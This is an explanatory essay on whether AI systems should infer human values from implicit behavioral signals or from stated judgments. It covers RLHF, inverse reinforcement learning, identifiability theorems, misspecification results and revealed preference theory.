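# Should AI Learn Human Values from Implicit Signals or from Stated Judgments?

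## Implicit signals, stated judgments and what is in dispute

An AI system that acts for people needs a way to find out what they want. Developers mostly ask them, for example by showing people two chatbot answers and having them mark the better one. Developers can also use what people do without meaning to report anything, such as what they click, how long they look at a page and how their bodies respond. Machine learning, economics, psychology and moral philosophy all bear on whether AI systems should rely on that kind of evidence instead of people's stated judgments.

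A person might say they want to read serious news but click on gossip in the evening, while their watch detects tension in their body when they read either. An assistant choosing tomorrow's articles would pick foreign affairs if it learned from the statement and celebrity news if it learned from the clicks. If it learned from the tension, it might pick no news at all, unless this person's body also tenses at things they enjoy.

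An *implicit signal* is evidence about what a person wants that the person did not intend as a report, such as the clicks and the tension. A *stated judgment* is a deliberate report of what someone prefers or thinks right, such as a rating, a comparison, an instruction or a reasoned answer. If the person still holds it after learning more and reflecting, it is a *considered judgment*. It is not yet known whether the wish for serious news is one, because nobody has asked this reader to think it over.

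### A scale of signals

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on how people give feedback to learning systems. It classifies feedback along nine dimensions, one of which is intent. People may intend to evaluate a system, instruct it or describe something to it, or they may give feedback unintentionally, through facial expressions, gaze or electrical responses in the brain when they notice an error. These categories suggest an ordering from involuntary to deliberate feedback.

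| Signal | What the person does | What a system still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Brain and body responses | Reacts, with no control over it or very little | Whether the reaction is liking, alarm or surprise, and at what |
| Reaction time | Answers quickly or slowly | Whether speed reflects a strong preference or an easy question |
| Gaze | Looks at something | Interest or confusion |
| Viewing time | Stays on a page or video | Enjoyment, or an empty chair |
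| Choices | Picks an option for their own ends | Which other options they knew about |
| Edits | Rewrites a draft | Which change mattered, and why |
| One-tap reactions | Presses a thumb or a heart | What pleased or annoyed them |
| Pairwise ratings | Marks the better of two answers | The reason, and how much better |
| Written instructions | Writes down what they want | Whatever the words leave out |
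| Considered judgments | Keeps to a view after reflection | Whether more reflection would change it |

Edits are implicit signals, while one-tap reactions are stated judgments. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) explains the distinction, drawing on older work on search engines. With implicit feedback, people are doing their own task and may not know that a system is learning from it. With explicit feedback, they use an interface to convey an assessment, such as a thumbs-up button that has no other use, and know that the system will treat it as one.

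Metz and colleagues instead draw the line by how much interpretation a signal needs. They write φ for the function that turns a raw measurement *m* into something a system can train on. For a button, φ(*m*) = *m*, but for a grimace, φ is itself a statistical model that can be wrong. By this definition, a spoken complaint counts as implicit because software has to interpret the words, even though the speaker plainly meant to report a judgment. Their formalism does show a drawback of the signals in the upper rows of the table, since a system that learns from a pulse or a glance relies on an additional model that can fail.

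### Why ratings are not revealed preferences

Researchers often don't make this distinction clearly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a chatbot on "Love" reactions, which they call implicit signals. But a user leaves one by pressing and holding on a message and selecting a heart, so the reaction is a report of approval, though a short and vague one.

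The same happens with pairwise ratings. A *revealed preference* is one that economists attribute to a person because the person's choices fit it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace the standard method of training chatbots on ratings back to revealed preference theory. That description does not fit ratings well. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the usual distinction, which is that revealed preferences show up in behavior under real constraints and trade-offs. A paid rater who marks answer A as the better one is answering a question, gives nothing up by doing so, and usually has no use for either answer.

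Some cases are borderline. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, and their makers train on the one the user selects, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The selection is an implicit signal if the user picks the picture in order to use it, but a stated judgment if the user clicks it because a pop-up asked which is better. The distinction matters for the dispute because the known faults of rating data come from one way of asking. They do not count against learning from behavior or show that every way of asking is as bad.

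### How systems learn from either

A *reward model* is a model that developers train to score an AI system's outputs as people would. In the common version, the model gives each answer a number *r*, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the comparisons people made, on the assumption that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If the scores are equal, the odds are even. If A leads by one point, about 73% of comparisons should favor it, and if it leads by two points, about 88% should.

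*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses such a model. Lambert describes three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. RLHF made ChatGPT possible and is now one part of a longer training process.

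*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes observed behavior and searches for a reward that would make it sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a lot of a given reward. If a driver takes the long way to work every day, the inverse method looks for goals which that route serves, such as avoiding a toll. It needs some assumption about how well the driver pursues those goals, and many different goals may fit the same route. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning from RLHF on the grounds that RLHF fits a reward to people's judgments without trying to explain their behavior.

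A reward model will fit whatever labels its developers supply, including clicks and mouse movements, so the choice of signal is separate from the choice of algorithm.

### The case for implicit signals

The practical argument for implicit signals is that they are plentiful, while few users give explicit feedback such as a thumbs-up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) puts that share at 1 to 3% of users. It takes the figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites a 2024 source. The figure is at least consistent with Meta's experience, where about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages drew a heart, although that is a share of messages, not users. Wang and colleagues add that people who leave ratings often hold extreme opinions, so the sample is skewed as well as small.

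Users who don't rate responses still leave signs of whether they were satisfied. Wang and colleagues studied 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT, and labels marked dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%. These labels depend on stated judgments more than the word "implicit" suggests. GPT-4 assigned them using criteria it had learned from conversations that users had marked with thumbs. Dissatisfied users also often write that the answer was wrong, which is an unrequested stated judgment. Some of the abundant data that people call implicit signals therefore consists of opinions that users volunteered.

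Implicit signals are also cheap. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that they are collected passively, without paid labeling, but also explains why they are hard to use. A satisfied user may not copy the answer, so not copying doesn't necessarily mean dislike. Users also copy some kinds of answers more than others, regardless of which they value more. They copy a block of code but not a few kind words, even when the kind words mattered more to them.

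Implicit signals also have an advantage in candor. *Alignment Revisited* notes that people's statements tend toward ideals and socially desirable answers. Our reader may have said "serious news" because it sounds better, whereas nobody was watching the late-night clicks. This advantage seems weaker than it first looks, since a person who knows that today's clicks shape tomorrow's articles can start clicking to influence them. It is strongest for the bodily responses at the top of the table, which are hard to produce at will but also the hardest to interpret.

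Finally, people may want things they cannot put into words. Lambert gives this as a reason RLHF exists, since it is much easier to recognize a good answer than to write one or specify what would make it good. Behavior might reveal still more of what people struggle to describe. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI agent better through choices than through written descriptions.

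### The case for asking

Records of behavior cover only the situations people have been in. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes this point about emergencies, which are rare in anyone's record and may matter most. But a person can state what an assistant should do if the person collapses, or give a rule for cases that have never come up.

People can also give reasons, and the reasons determine how far a judgment should carry over to new cases. If our reader clicks on gossip because the serious articles are badly written, the remedy is better articles. This is also an argument against most current ways of asking people for judgments. A pairwise comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer or how strongly, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out, and the rater can't use it to express a wish that neither answer meets.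 Even when raters can mark how much better an answer is, developers commonly reduce the mark to a plain win or loss before training.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) used a language model to sort the reasons users gave, in their own words, for their ratings of a chatbot's answers in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations explicitly attributed the preference to agreement in values, while general quality was the dominant reason. The true share could be higher, because people do not always write down their real reason. Still, a developer who treats such ratings as judgments about values is mostly measuring other things, especially the general quality of the answers.

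The last advantage is that a person can take a statement back. They can reply that the assistant misunderstood, or that on reflection they were wrong. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) goes further, arguing that values develop as people articulate them, so a good interface would help people work out what they think as well as record it. If that is right, asking people about their values partly shapes those values. Advocates of implicit signals can fairly object that whoever words the question has some influence over the answer.

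### What the signals are supposed to be evidence of

Gabriel lists six things an AI system might align with. The objections summarize his, and the middle column applies each target to the person reading the news.

| Target | What the assistant would provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Serious news, to the letter | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose, as with King Midas |
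| Expressed intentions | What the reader meant by "serious news" | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | Gossip | People choose things that harm them, and get used to having little |
| Informed preferences | What the reader would want if rational and informed | Someone must correct the observed preferences, and harmful aims may survive |
| Interests or well-being | Whatever is good for the reader | It does not settle conflicts between people's claims |
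| Values | What the assistant ought to do, by the reader's or society's moral beliefs | Someone must decide which values, and whose |

Gabriel himself favors principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, and these would draw on several of the six.

The proposal to learn from implicit signals fits most naturally with revealed preferences and inherits the objections to them, but the signals can also be evidence of other things. A tense body may be poor evidence of what someone prefers but decent evidence of their *welfare*, meaning how well their life goes for them, which can differ from what they choose. Clicks could help estimate informed preferences once someone has corrected for ignorance and habit. A person can therefore accept implicit signals as evidence while rejecting revealed preferences as the goal. The proposal is much harder to defend when it replaces stated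 judgments altogether, because then nothing people say can correct the assistant's guess about what their signals mean.

Alignment researchers have seldom made clear which target they mean. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Most (82%) used preferences to represent values, while 9% started from principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% relied on maximizing a utility function, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow.

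The reviewers began with four well-known papers, all close to the RLHF tradition, and drew the rest from papers that cite those four, so it is unsurprising that preferences dominate. Two readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined value, which makes the 82% figure more reliable than the 79%. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) rightly cautions that the findings describe this sample and not every approach.

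McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view by a different method in a second review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. They searched a general database of publications, analyzed 172 papers, and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. The term does seem to be loosely defined, though exactly how loosely is uncertain.

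### Stability, prediction and authority

Arguments about implicit signals often run together three tests that a signal can pass or fail separately.

*Stability* is whether the same person would give the same signal again. Psychologists measure it by *test-retest reliability*, the correlation between the same people's scores on a measure taken twice. Ratings can be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often produce a rating without holding any opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also point out that consistency is not enough, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is consistent but answers a different question from the one asked.

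*Prediction* concerns whether we can use a signal to infer anything beyond the signal itself. *Predictive validity* is the strength of its correlation with a later or separate outcome, and *incremental validity* is how much it improves prediction once self-reports are already in use. The *criterion* is the outcome that a study treats as the truth. Chang and colleagues score their model of mouse and eye movements by how often it predicts the preference that the same users reported, so their criterion is the stated judgment. A company that scores its system by *engagement*, meaning logged clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits, uses behavior as its criterion. Both can report high accuracy, but the figures would not be comparable.

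*Authority* is whether what a signal predicts should count as the person's values. Gabriel argues that no amount of data on what people do can settle what an assistant ought to do, because people can be mistaken in what they do. Suppose the reader's taste for gossip holds steady for ten years and predicts the next click better than anything the reader says. The clicks would then meet the criteria of stability and prediction, but the reader could still sincerely wish to be reading something else.

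## What behavior can reveal about goals in theory

A developer who has only the news reader's clicks must assume something about how wishes lead to clicks. In machine learning the usual assumption is that people pick better options more often than worse ones, but slip at random:

P(*a*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*a*′))

P(*a*) is the probability that the person picks option *a*, and *R*(*a*), the reward, is how much they value it. The function exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The sum Σ runs over every option *a*′ the person could pick, including *a* itself, so the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably value guides choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. If β is negative, they tend to take worse options.

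If a person's choices fit this formula with a positive β, researchers call that person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the one developers use to fit reward models to ratings.

### Treating almost anything as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply the formula to many kinds of evidence besides ordinary choices. A developer has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what each option would mean for the robot's behavior. The robot can then work backward from the choice to the rewards that would make it likely.

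| Evidence | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two robot paths on show | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have taken | The path itself |
| Correction | Every way of pushing the robot's arm | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Press the button or do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on |
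| Instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | All the paths that comply with it |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past actions that would have led to it |

The last row is the most surprising. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet. People must have been walking around the carpet, so the robot can infer that it should too, although it never saw anyone walk.

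Jeon and colleagues use "implicit" to describe the set of options a person chooses from, which differs from its meaning in "implicit signal". A spoken instruction therefore counts as an implicit choice in their sense, even though it is a stated judgment.

Relying on an unseen set of options is also risky, as they acknowledge, because the developer may be wrong about what the options were. The carpet may be spotless because someone laid it yesterday. If the news page carried no serious articles last night, the reader's click on gossip doesn't show a lack of interest in serious news. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in 2020 and found that it can be catastrophic in some cases.

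### Three explanations of one habit

Even with the right options, the formula leaves a deeper ambiguity. If a canteen offers someone cake or fruit every day and they take cake 73% of the time, at least three explanations fit equally well.

| Explanation | What the person values | How they choose | Predicted share of cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | Cake, by 1 unit | Slips at random (β = 1) | exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 73% |
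| Contrarian | Fruit, by 1 unit | Tends to pick what they value less (β = −1) | exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−1)) = 73% |
| Tempted | Fruit, by 1 unit | Slips at random (β = 1), but the sight of cake adds 2 units to its pull | exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 73% |

An assistant should order cake for the cake lover and fruit for the contrarian. It should also order fruit for the tempted person, and perhaps keep the cake out of sight. Observing another year of lunches would make the 73% estimate more precise, but it would not show which of the three people the assistant is serving.

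New situations seem more promising, but a developer can use them to decide between explanations only after limiting which explanations are allowed. When ordering a day ahead, with no cake in view, the tempted person should mostly order fruit and the cake lover should still order cake. But a switch to fruit would rule out only the simplest kind of cake lover, because someone could value cake at lunch and also enjoy placing virtuous orders the day before.

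A milder ambiguity is between how strongly a person prefers something and how reliably they choose it. If cake is worth half a unit more and β = 2, the predicted chance of choosing cake is also 73%, because only the product of β and *R* affects the prediction. This is mostly harmless, since the person prefers cake either way, but it would matter for an assistant that had to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

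### The impossibility theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that the problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which represents their values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into actions and includes their reasoning, habits and biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, *p*(*R*) = π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation.

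They assume that an observer knows an agent's policy π perfectly and wants to recover its reward function *R*. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Behavior alone therefore rules out no goals.

This ambiguity could cause large losses in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing that matters, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity, though more environments may not help if the person is irrational.

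The obvious reply is that the contrarian is a silly explanation and that we should prefer simple ones. Scientists do this all the time, since endlessly many theories fit any set of data. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that reproduces the person's behavior must contain a description of that behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the description alone. Three absurd explanations add almost nothing to it:

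- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values taking exactly the actions they take, and is perfectly rational.
- The person hates taking exactly the actions they take, and is perfectly perverse.

These explanations are all nearly as short as possible. An assistant that accepted the one in which the person is perfectly rational would conclude that the person never makes mistakes.

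Simplicity also fails to distinguish any sensible explanation from its opposite. Putting one minus sign in front of the rewards and another in the planner turns the cake lover into the contrarian, for example, but adds only a few symbols and leaves the behavior unchanged.

These results depend on using a programming language in which such small operations are short. Ordinary languages qualify, although someone could devise one in which the right answer was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, partly because it must specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. The minus-sign result doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is a serious problem by itself because an assistant that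 can't tell a goal from its opposite can't safely act on either.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without proving a theorem. He imagined an "easy" version of the problem: given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thought even this version was still wide open.

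Christiano reasons that if a developer wants a system that drives as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is a better model. But a perfectly accurate model would only imitate the expert, mistakes included. To drive better than the expert, the system must identify which parts of the expert's behavior to discard, and predictive accuracy doesn't help with that. He therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair".

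He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains. A driver going from one place to another behaves roughly rationally and has an obvious goal, but someone designing a city or running a company does not fit so neatly. Learning to predict the news reader's next click is closer to imitation. These arguments don't rule out a recommender system doing that well, but they are a problem for a developer who calls the result the reader's values.

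### When the assumed error is wrong

In practice, developers choose an error model, usually the noisy-choice formula, and hope it is close enough. Several groups have asked how close it needs to be.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out exactly which mistaken assumptions do little harm under the noisy-choice model. For example, if a developer assumes β = 1 when the true value is 3, the inferred rewards are three times too large but in the right order. The order is right for any positive true β, which excludes the contrarian, whose β is negative.

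A developer who only needs to know which option is best can tolerate more error, because the person just has to pick that option most often. Suppose fruit is worth 1 unit more than cake, and the sight of cake adds half a unit to its appeal. The person then takes fruit 62% of the time, so the developer correctly concludes that fruit is better but underestimates by how much. If the sight of cake adds 2 units instead, the developer wrongly concludes that cake is better. The stricter assumption that people always choose the best option allows no errors.

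Short-sightedness is a more realistic bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated walker who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is out of view. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A program with a correct model of the bias could still learn a lot from biased behavior.

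#### A hopeful result

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a slightly wrong model of a person can, in the worst case, lead to very wrong conclusions about their goals. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct an imaginary person who acts almost exactly as the model predicts but has very different goals from the inferred ones. The construction is contrived, because the imaginary person is oddly attracted to exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

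Their other theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out such people. Roughly, as someone's liking for chocolate grows, they never switch back toward vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/*c* times the error in the model of the person, where *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens away from the best-fitting goal. Better models of people would therefore put tighter limits on how wrong the inferred goals can be. However, Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the assumption.

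They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually shifted their assumed model of the player from a near-perfect pilot toward this imitation. As the model got closer to the imitation, the estimate of where the players were trying to land became more accurate.

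This is encouraging, but the test was easy in that the program had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the pad. It assumed that the players wanted to land, so it didn't have to infer whether they preferred to crash.

The theorem is also hard to use because the model's error is the gap between what the person does and what the model would predict given their true goals. A developer who doesn't know those goals can't measure that gap. In the example of the tempted person, the noisy-choice model fits their 73% perfectly by inferring that they like cake. Given their true values, it would have predicted 27%, but the developer sees only the perfect fit, not the 46-point error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that any behavior in which every action has some chance of occurring can be explained as the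 noisily rational pursuit of some reward, which need not be the person's real one.

#### A pessimistic result

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that even tiny errors in the assumed model of behavior can remove any guarantee about the inferred reward. One of their examples is an error in the discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly, and published estimates vary widely.

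Suppose a developer assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and considers a reward function that gives a reward of 90 for entering a shop and a penalty of 100 one step later. Since 0.9 × 100 = 90, the two cancel, and behavior can't reveal whether they are part of the person's values. If the true factor is 0.91, the later penalty counts for 91, and the visit has a net penalty of 1, which is as large as the whole difference between cake and fruit. A reward of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000 would also cancel at 0.9, but at 0.91 they leave a net penalty of 100, enough to outweigh everything else the person cares about. The same problem arises if the developer is slightly wrong about what happens after each action.

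Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems concerns small changes in observed behavior. Someone who takes cake 50.1% of the time behaves almost like someone who takes it 49.9% of the time, yet the inferred preferences are opposite. This seems less worrying if the person is nearly indifferent, because little is at stake. Their measure of distance does not reflect this, since it compares how two reward functions rank courses of action and ignores how strong the preferences are. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly could produce the same data.

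The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they consider different sets of possible goals. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one goal fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and that the earlier paper's measure of error can be tiny even when two goals rank everything in opposite order. But their own results concern what a developer can guarantee, and a sensible program would probably not infer a reward of 9,000 for entering a shop. They accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the trouble. But any restriction must keep the person's real goals, which is easy to ensure in Lunar Lander, much harder for what someone wants from the news, and harder still for what they want from life.

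#### Later work

Research since then has found more favorable cases, usually by adding assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal. The learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own behavior does, but only if a reward close to the true one explains what the expert did. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee such transfer without identifying the reward completely. This helps when someone's way of choosing is known but many goals fit their behavior, though it doesn't distinguish a bias from a goal.

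Other papers drop assumptions made in earlier work. Most methods treat a person's habits as fixed, while *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning what to do. This is more realistic in most situations, but it does not cover systems that change the behavior they learn from. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from an agent's goals to its beliefs about the world. Behavior does not fully determine these beliefs either, and they affect what the agent will do when circumstances change.

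### Ways around the theorem

#### Supplying the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People infer each other's wishes every day and often agree about them. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake.

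One such assumption is that people don't systematically choose what they value less. This rules out the contrarian and seems safe. Deciding between the cake lover and the tempted person requires a more debatable assumption, such as that a choice people regret is a mistake. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, an interview with Davey (2018), the researcher Owain Evans gives a similar case of someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute party. Going to the party could result from a bias, or it could show that they value living for the moment.

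People do not always agree about such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They cite another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer could try to learn the shared assumptions by watching how people judge one another, but those judgments are also behavior that needs interpreting. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to separate mistakes from preferences.

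Current methods require researchers to specify a good deal by hand. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations and comparisons to infer how much weight an agent gives to different values. They start with a list of the relevant values and assume that these mainly guide what the agent does. They tested the method on simulated agents, once in a firefighting task and once in choosing routes through a road network. The method may well work when its assumptions are true, but these tests don't provide evidence that they are true of people.

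Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. In one version, she wants his money, estimates her chances from the cards, and calls his bet if she expects to win. In the other, she wants to flatter him by losing, estimates her chances from his confident manner, and calls if she expects to lose. She calls in both cases, so an observer can tell which goal she has only from her reasoning.

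The theorem concerns only what people do, not how they decide to do it, so it does not exclude this kind of evidence. In principle, this is an argument for using brain activity. But it would still be hard to establish that a given pattern in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning.

#### Learning biases where the goal is known

Perhaps a developer could measure people's errors on tasks with a known goal and apply the result to other tasks. Suppose the canteen's customer earns money for picking the heavier of two boxes. How often they pick the lighter one measures their random error and gives a value for β.

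Shah and colleagues explored a version of this idea in 2019, learning biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, the study concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. The example shows part of the difficulty. Boxes don't tempt anyone, so a β measured on boxes would not reveal the 2 units of temptation. The developer has to assume that people go wrong in similar ways in both tasks, and that the person adopted the goal they were given. Someone who was bored, or wanted to spare their back, would look more error-prone than they are.

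#### Using the connections between values

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from a different problem, which is that people never get to demonstrate most of what they value. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would certainly rather not have one there. He argues that an AI system could work this out because people value many things for the sake of others. In his account, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about.

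His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. If her only reason is to avoid flu, the value of the shot depends on how much she thinks it lowers her risk and how bad she thinks flu would be. Suppose she counts flu as a loss of 10 units and expects the shot to cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The shot is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units to her. Conversely, someone who sees her get the shot can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict other things she would do to avoid it.

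This seems a good answer to Gabriel's objection that records of behavior miss rare emergencies. It can also help identify isolated mistakes. If we know Ben hates anchovies and see him pick up a can of them, he probably mistook it for tuna.

It doesn't get around the theorem, though, and de Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that it does. He assumes that the system has already inferred some values correctly. His formula adds up values weighted by probabilities, so reversing the sign of everything Miriam values in itself also reverses the sign of everything she values as a means. A Miriam who wants flu and reliably acts against her own wishes would get the same shot. He also leaves open what a system should do about values that depend on false beliefs, such as the value someone places on smoking because they think it is harmless.

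### Statements also need an error model

None of this is by itself a reason to rely on stated judgments instead. Christiano's lookup table covers what people say as well as what they do, and his argument allows the system to ask questions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies if some of the actions are answers to questions.

Suppose someone asks the canteen's customer every day which dessert they prefer, and the customer answers "fruit" 73% of the time. They may value fruit 1 unit more than cake and report this with random errors. Or they may value cake 1 unit more, while the wish to sound healthy adds 2 units in favour of saying "fruit". The arithmetic is the same as before, except that the wish to make a good impression replaces temptation.

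Jeon and colleagues use the noisy-choice formula for both kinds of evidence, and two of their examples show why even plain statements need interpreting. In the first, a robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still, so the robot has to consider what else the person might have said. In the second, people reward or punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected, so a thumbs-down may mean that an answer was bad, or that it was good but the user had hoped for better.

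Asking people lets them comment on their own behavior. The customer might say, "I take the cake because it's there, and I wish I didn't." This favors the explanation that the customer is giving in to temptation, if people are usually right about such things. That assumption also needs checking, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

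A developer who combines the two kinds of evidence still needs such assumptions. Jeon and colleagues suggest multiplying the probabilities of the different signals, which treats their errors as independent. If the customer chooses cake 73% of the time and says "fruit" 73% of the time, and the developer uses β = 1 for both, the best fit is a person who doesn't care which dessert they get. That would be equally wrong for a cake lover who wants to sound healthy and a fruit lover who gives in to temptation. To do better, the developer has to decide which signal is distorted, and by how much.

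## When a choice shows what is good for the chooser

Economists had to decide which signals to trust long before AI developers did. Most assumed that people choose what is best for them, so they treated choices as reliable evidence and doubted what people said. The theory behind this goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to describe what shoppers buy without making claims about their minds.

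### Revealed preference

In Samuelson's theory, a shopper who buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B reveals a preference for A. These preferences form a ranking only if the shopper never buys B when they can afford A. Economists call this consistency condition the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four coffees and one tea. One coffee and four teas would have cost only $6. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $9 on one coffee and four teas, although last week's basket would now cost $6. The shopper chose each basket over the other when both were affordable, so no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both purchases.

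If someone's choices pass this test, and a stricter one that rules out longer circles, an economist can summarize them in a utility function, which gives higher numbers to whatever the person would pick. This helps with prediction, since someone who took blueberries over huckleberries yesterday will probably do so again tomorrow. But saying that blueberries are better for them is a further claim. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, call the preferences that represent a person's actual interests *normative preferences*, and note that economists usually assume these match the revealed ones. That assumption is reasonable for a ten-year-old choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but less so for a worker who puts all their retirement savings into their employer's shares, since workers in one survey rated such shares, on average, as less risky than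 a diversified fund.

Some critics argue that even using revealed preference theory for prediction depends on facts about minds. For example, a reader who clicks on a misleading headline has chosen the article they expected, not the one they got. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that theorists must refer to some mental states, but only to describe the options a person is choosing between. On this view, preference itself can still be a pattern in behavior. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) disputes this and other recent defenses. Thoma's position seems tenable for describing choices, but someone can accept it and still doubt that the choices are good for the chooser.

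### One choice, several motives

Amartya Sen made the best-known case for that doubt. In 1973 he pointed out that two prisoners who refuse to betray each other may behave as if each cared about the other's sentence, when each cares only about their own and is following a moral code. In 1977 he distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because hearing about it makes them miserable acts from sympathy, and gains if they succeed. If it doesn't affect how they feel but they try to stop it because they think it is wrong, they act from commitment, and may end up worse off in their own view.

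Manners have a similar effect. In a later example of Sen's, a guest takes nothing from a bowl with one apple left, but takes an apple if there are two. This violates the consistency condition, because the guest chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other. The guest would like an apple in both cases but has a rule against taking the last one, so the choices are not confused.

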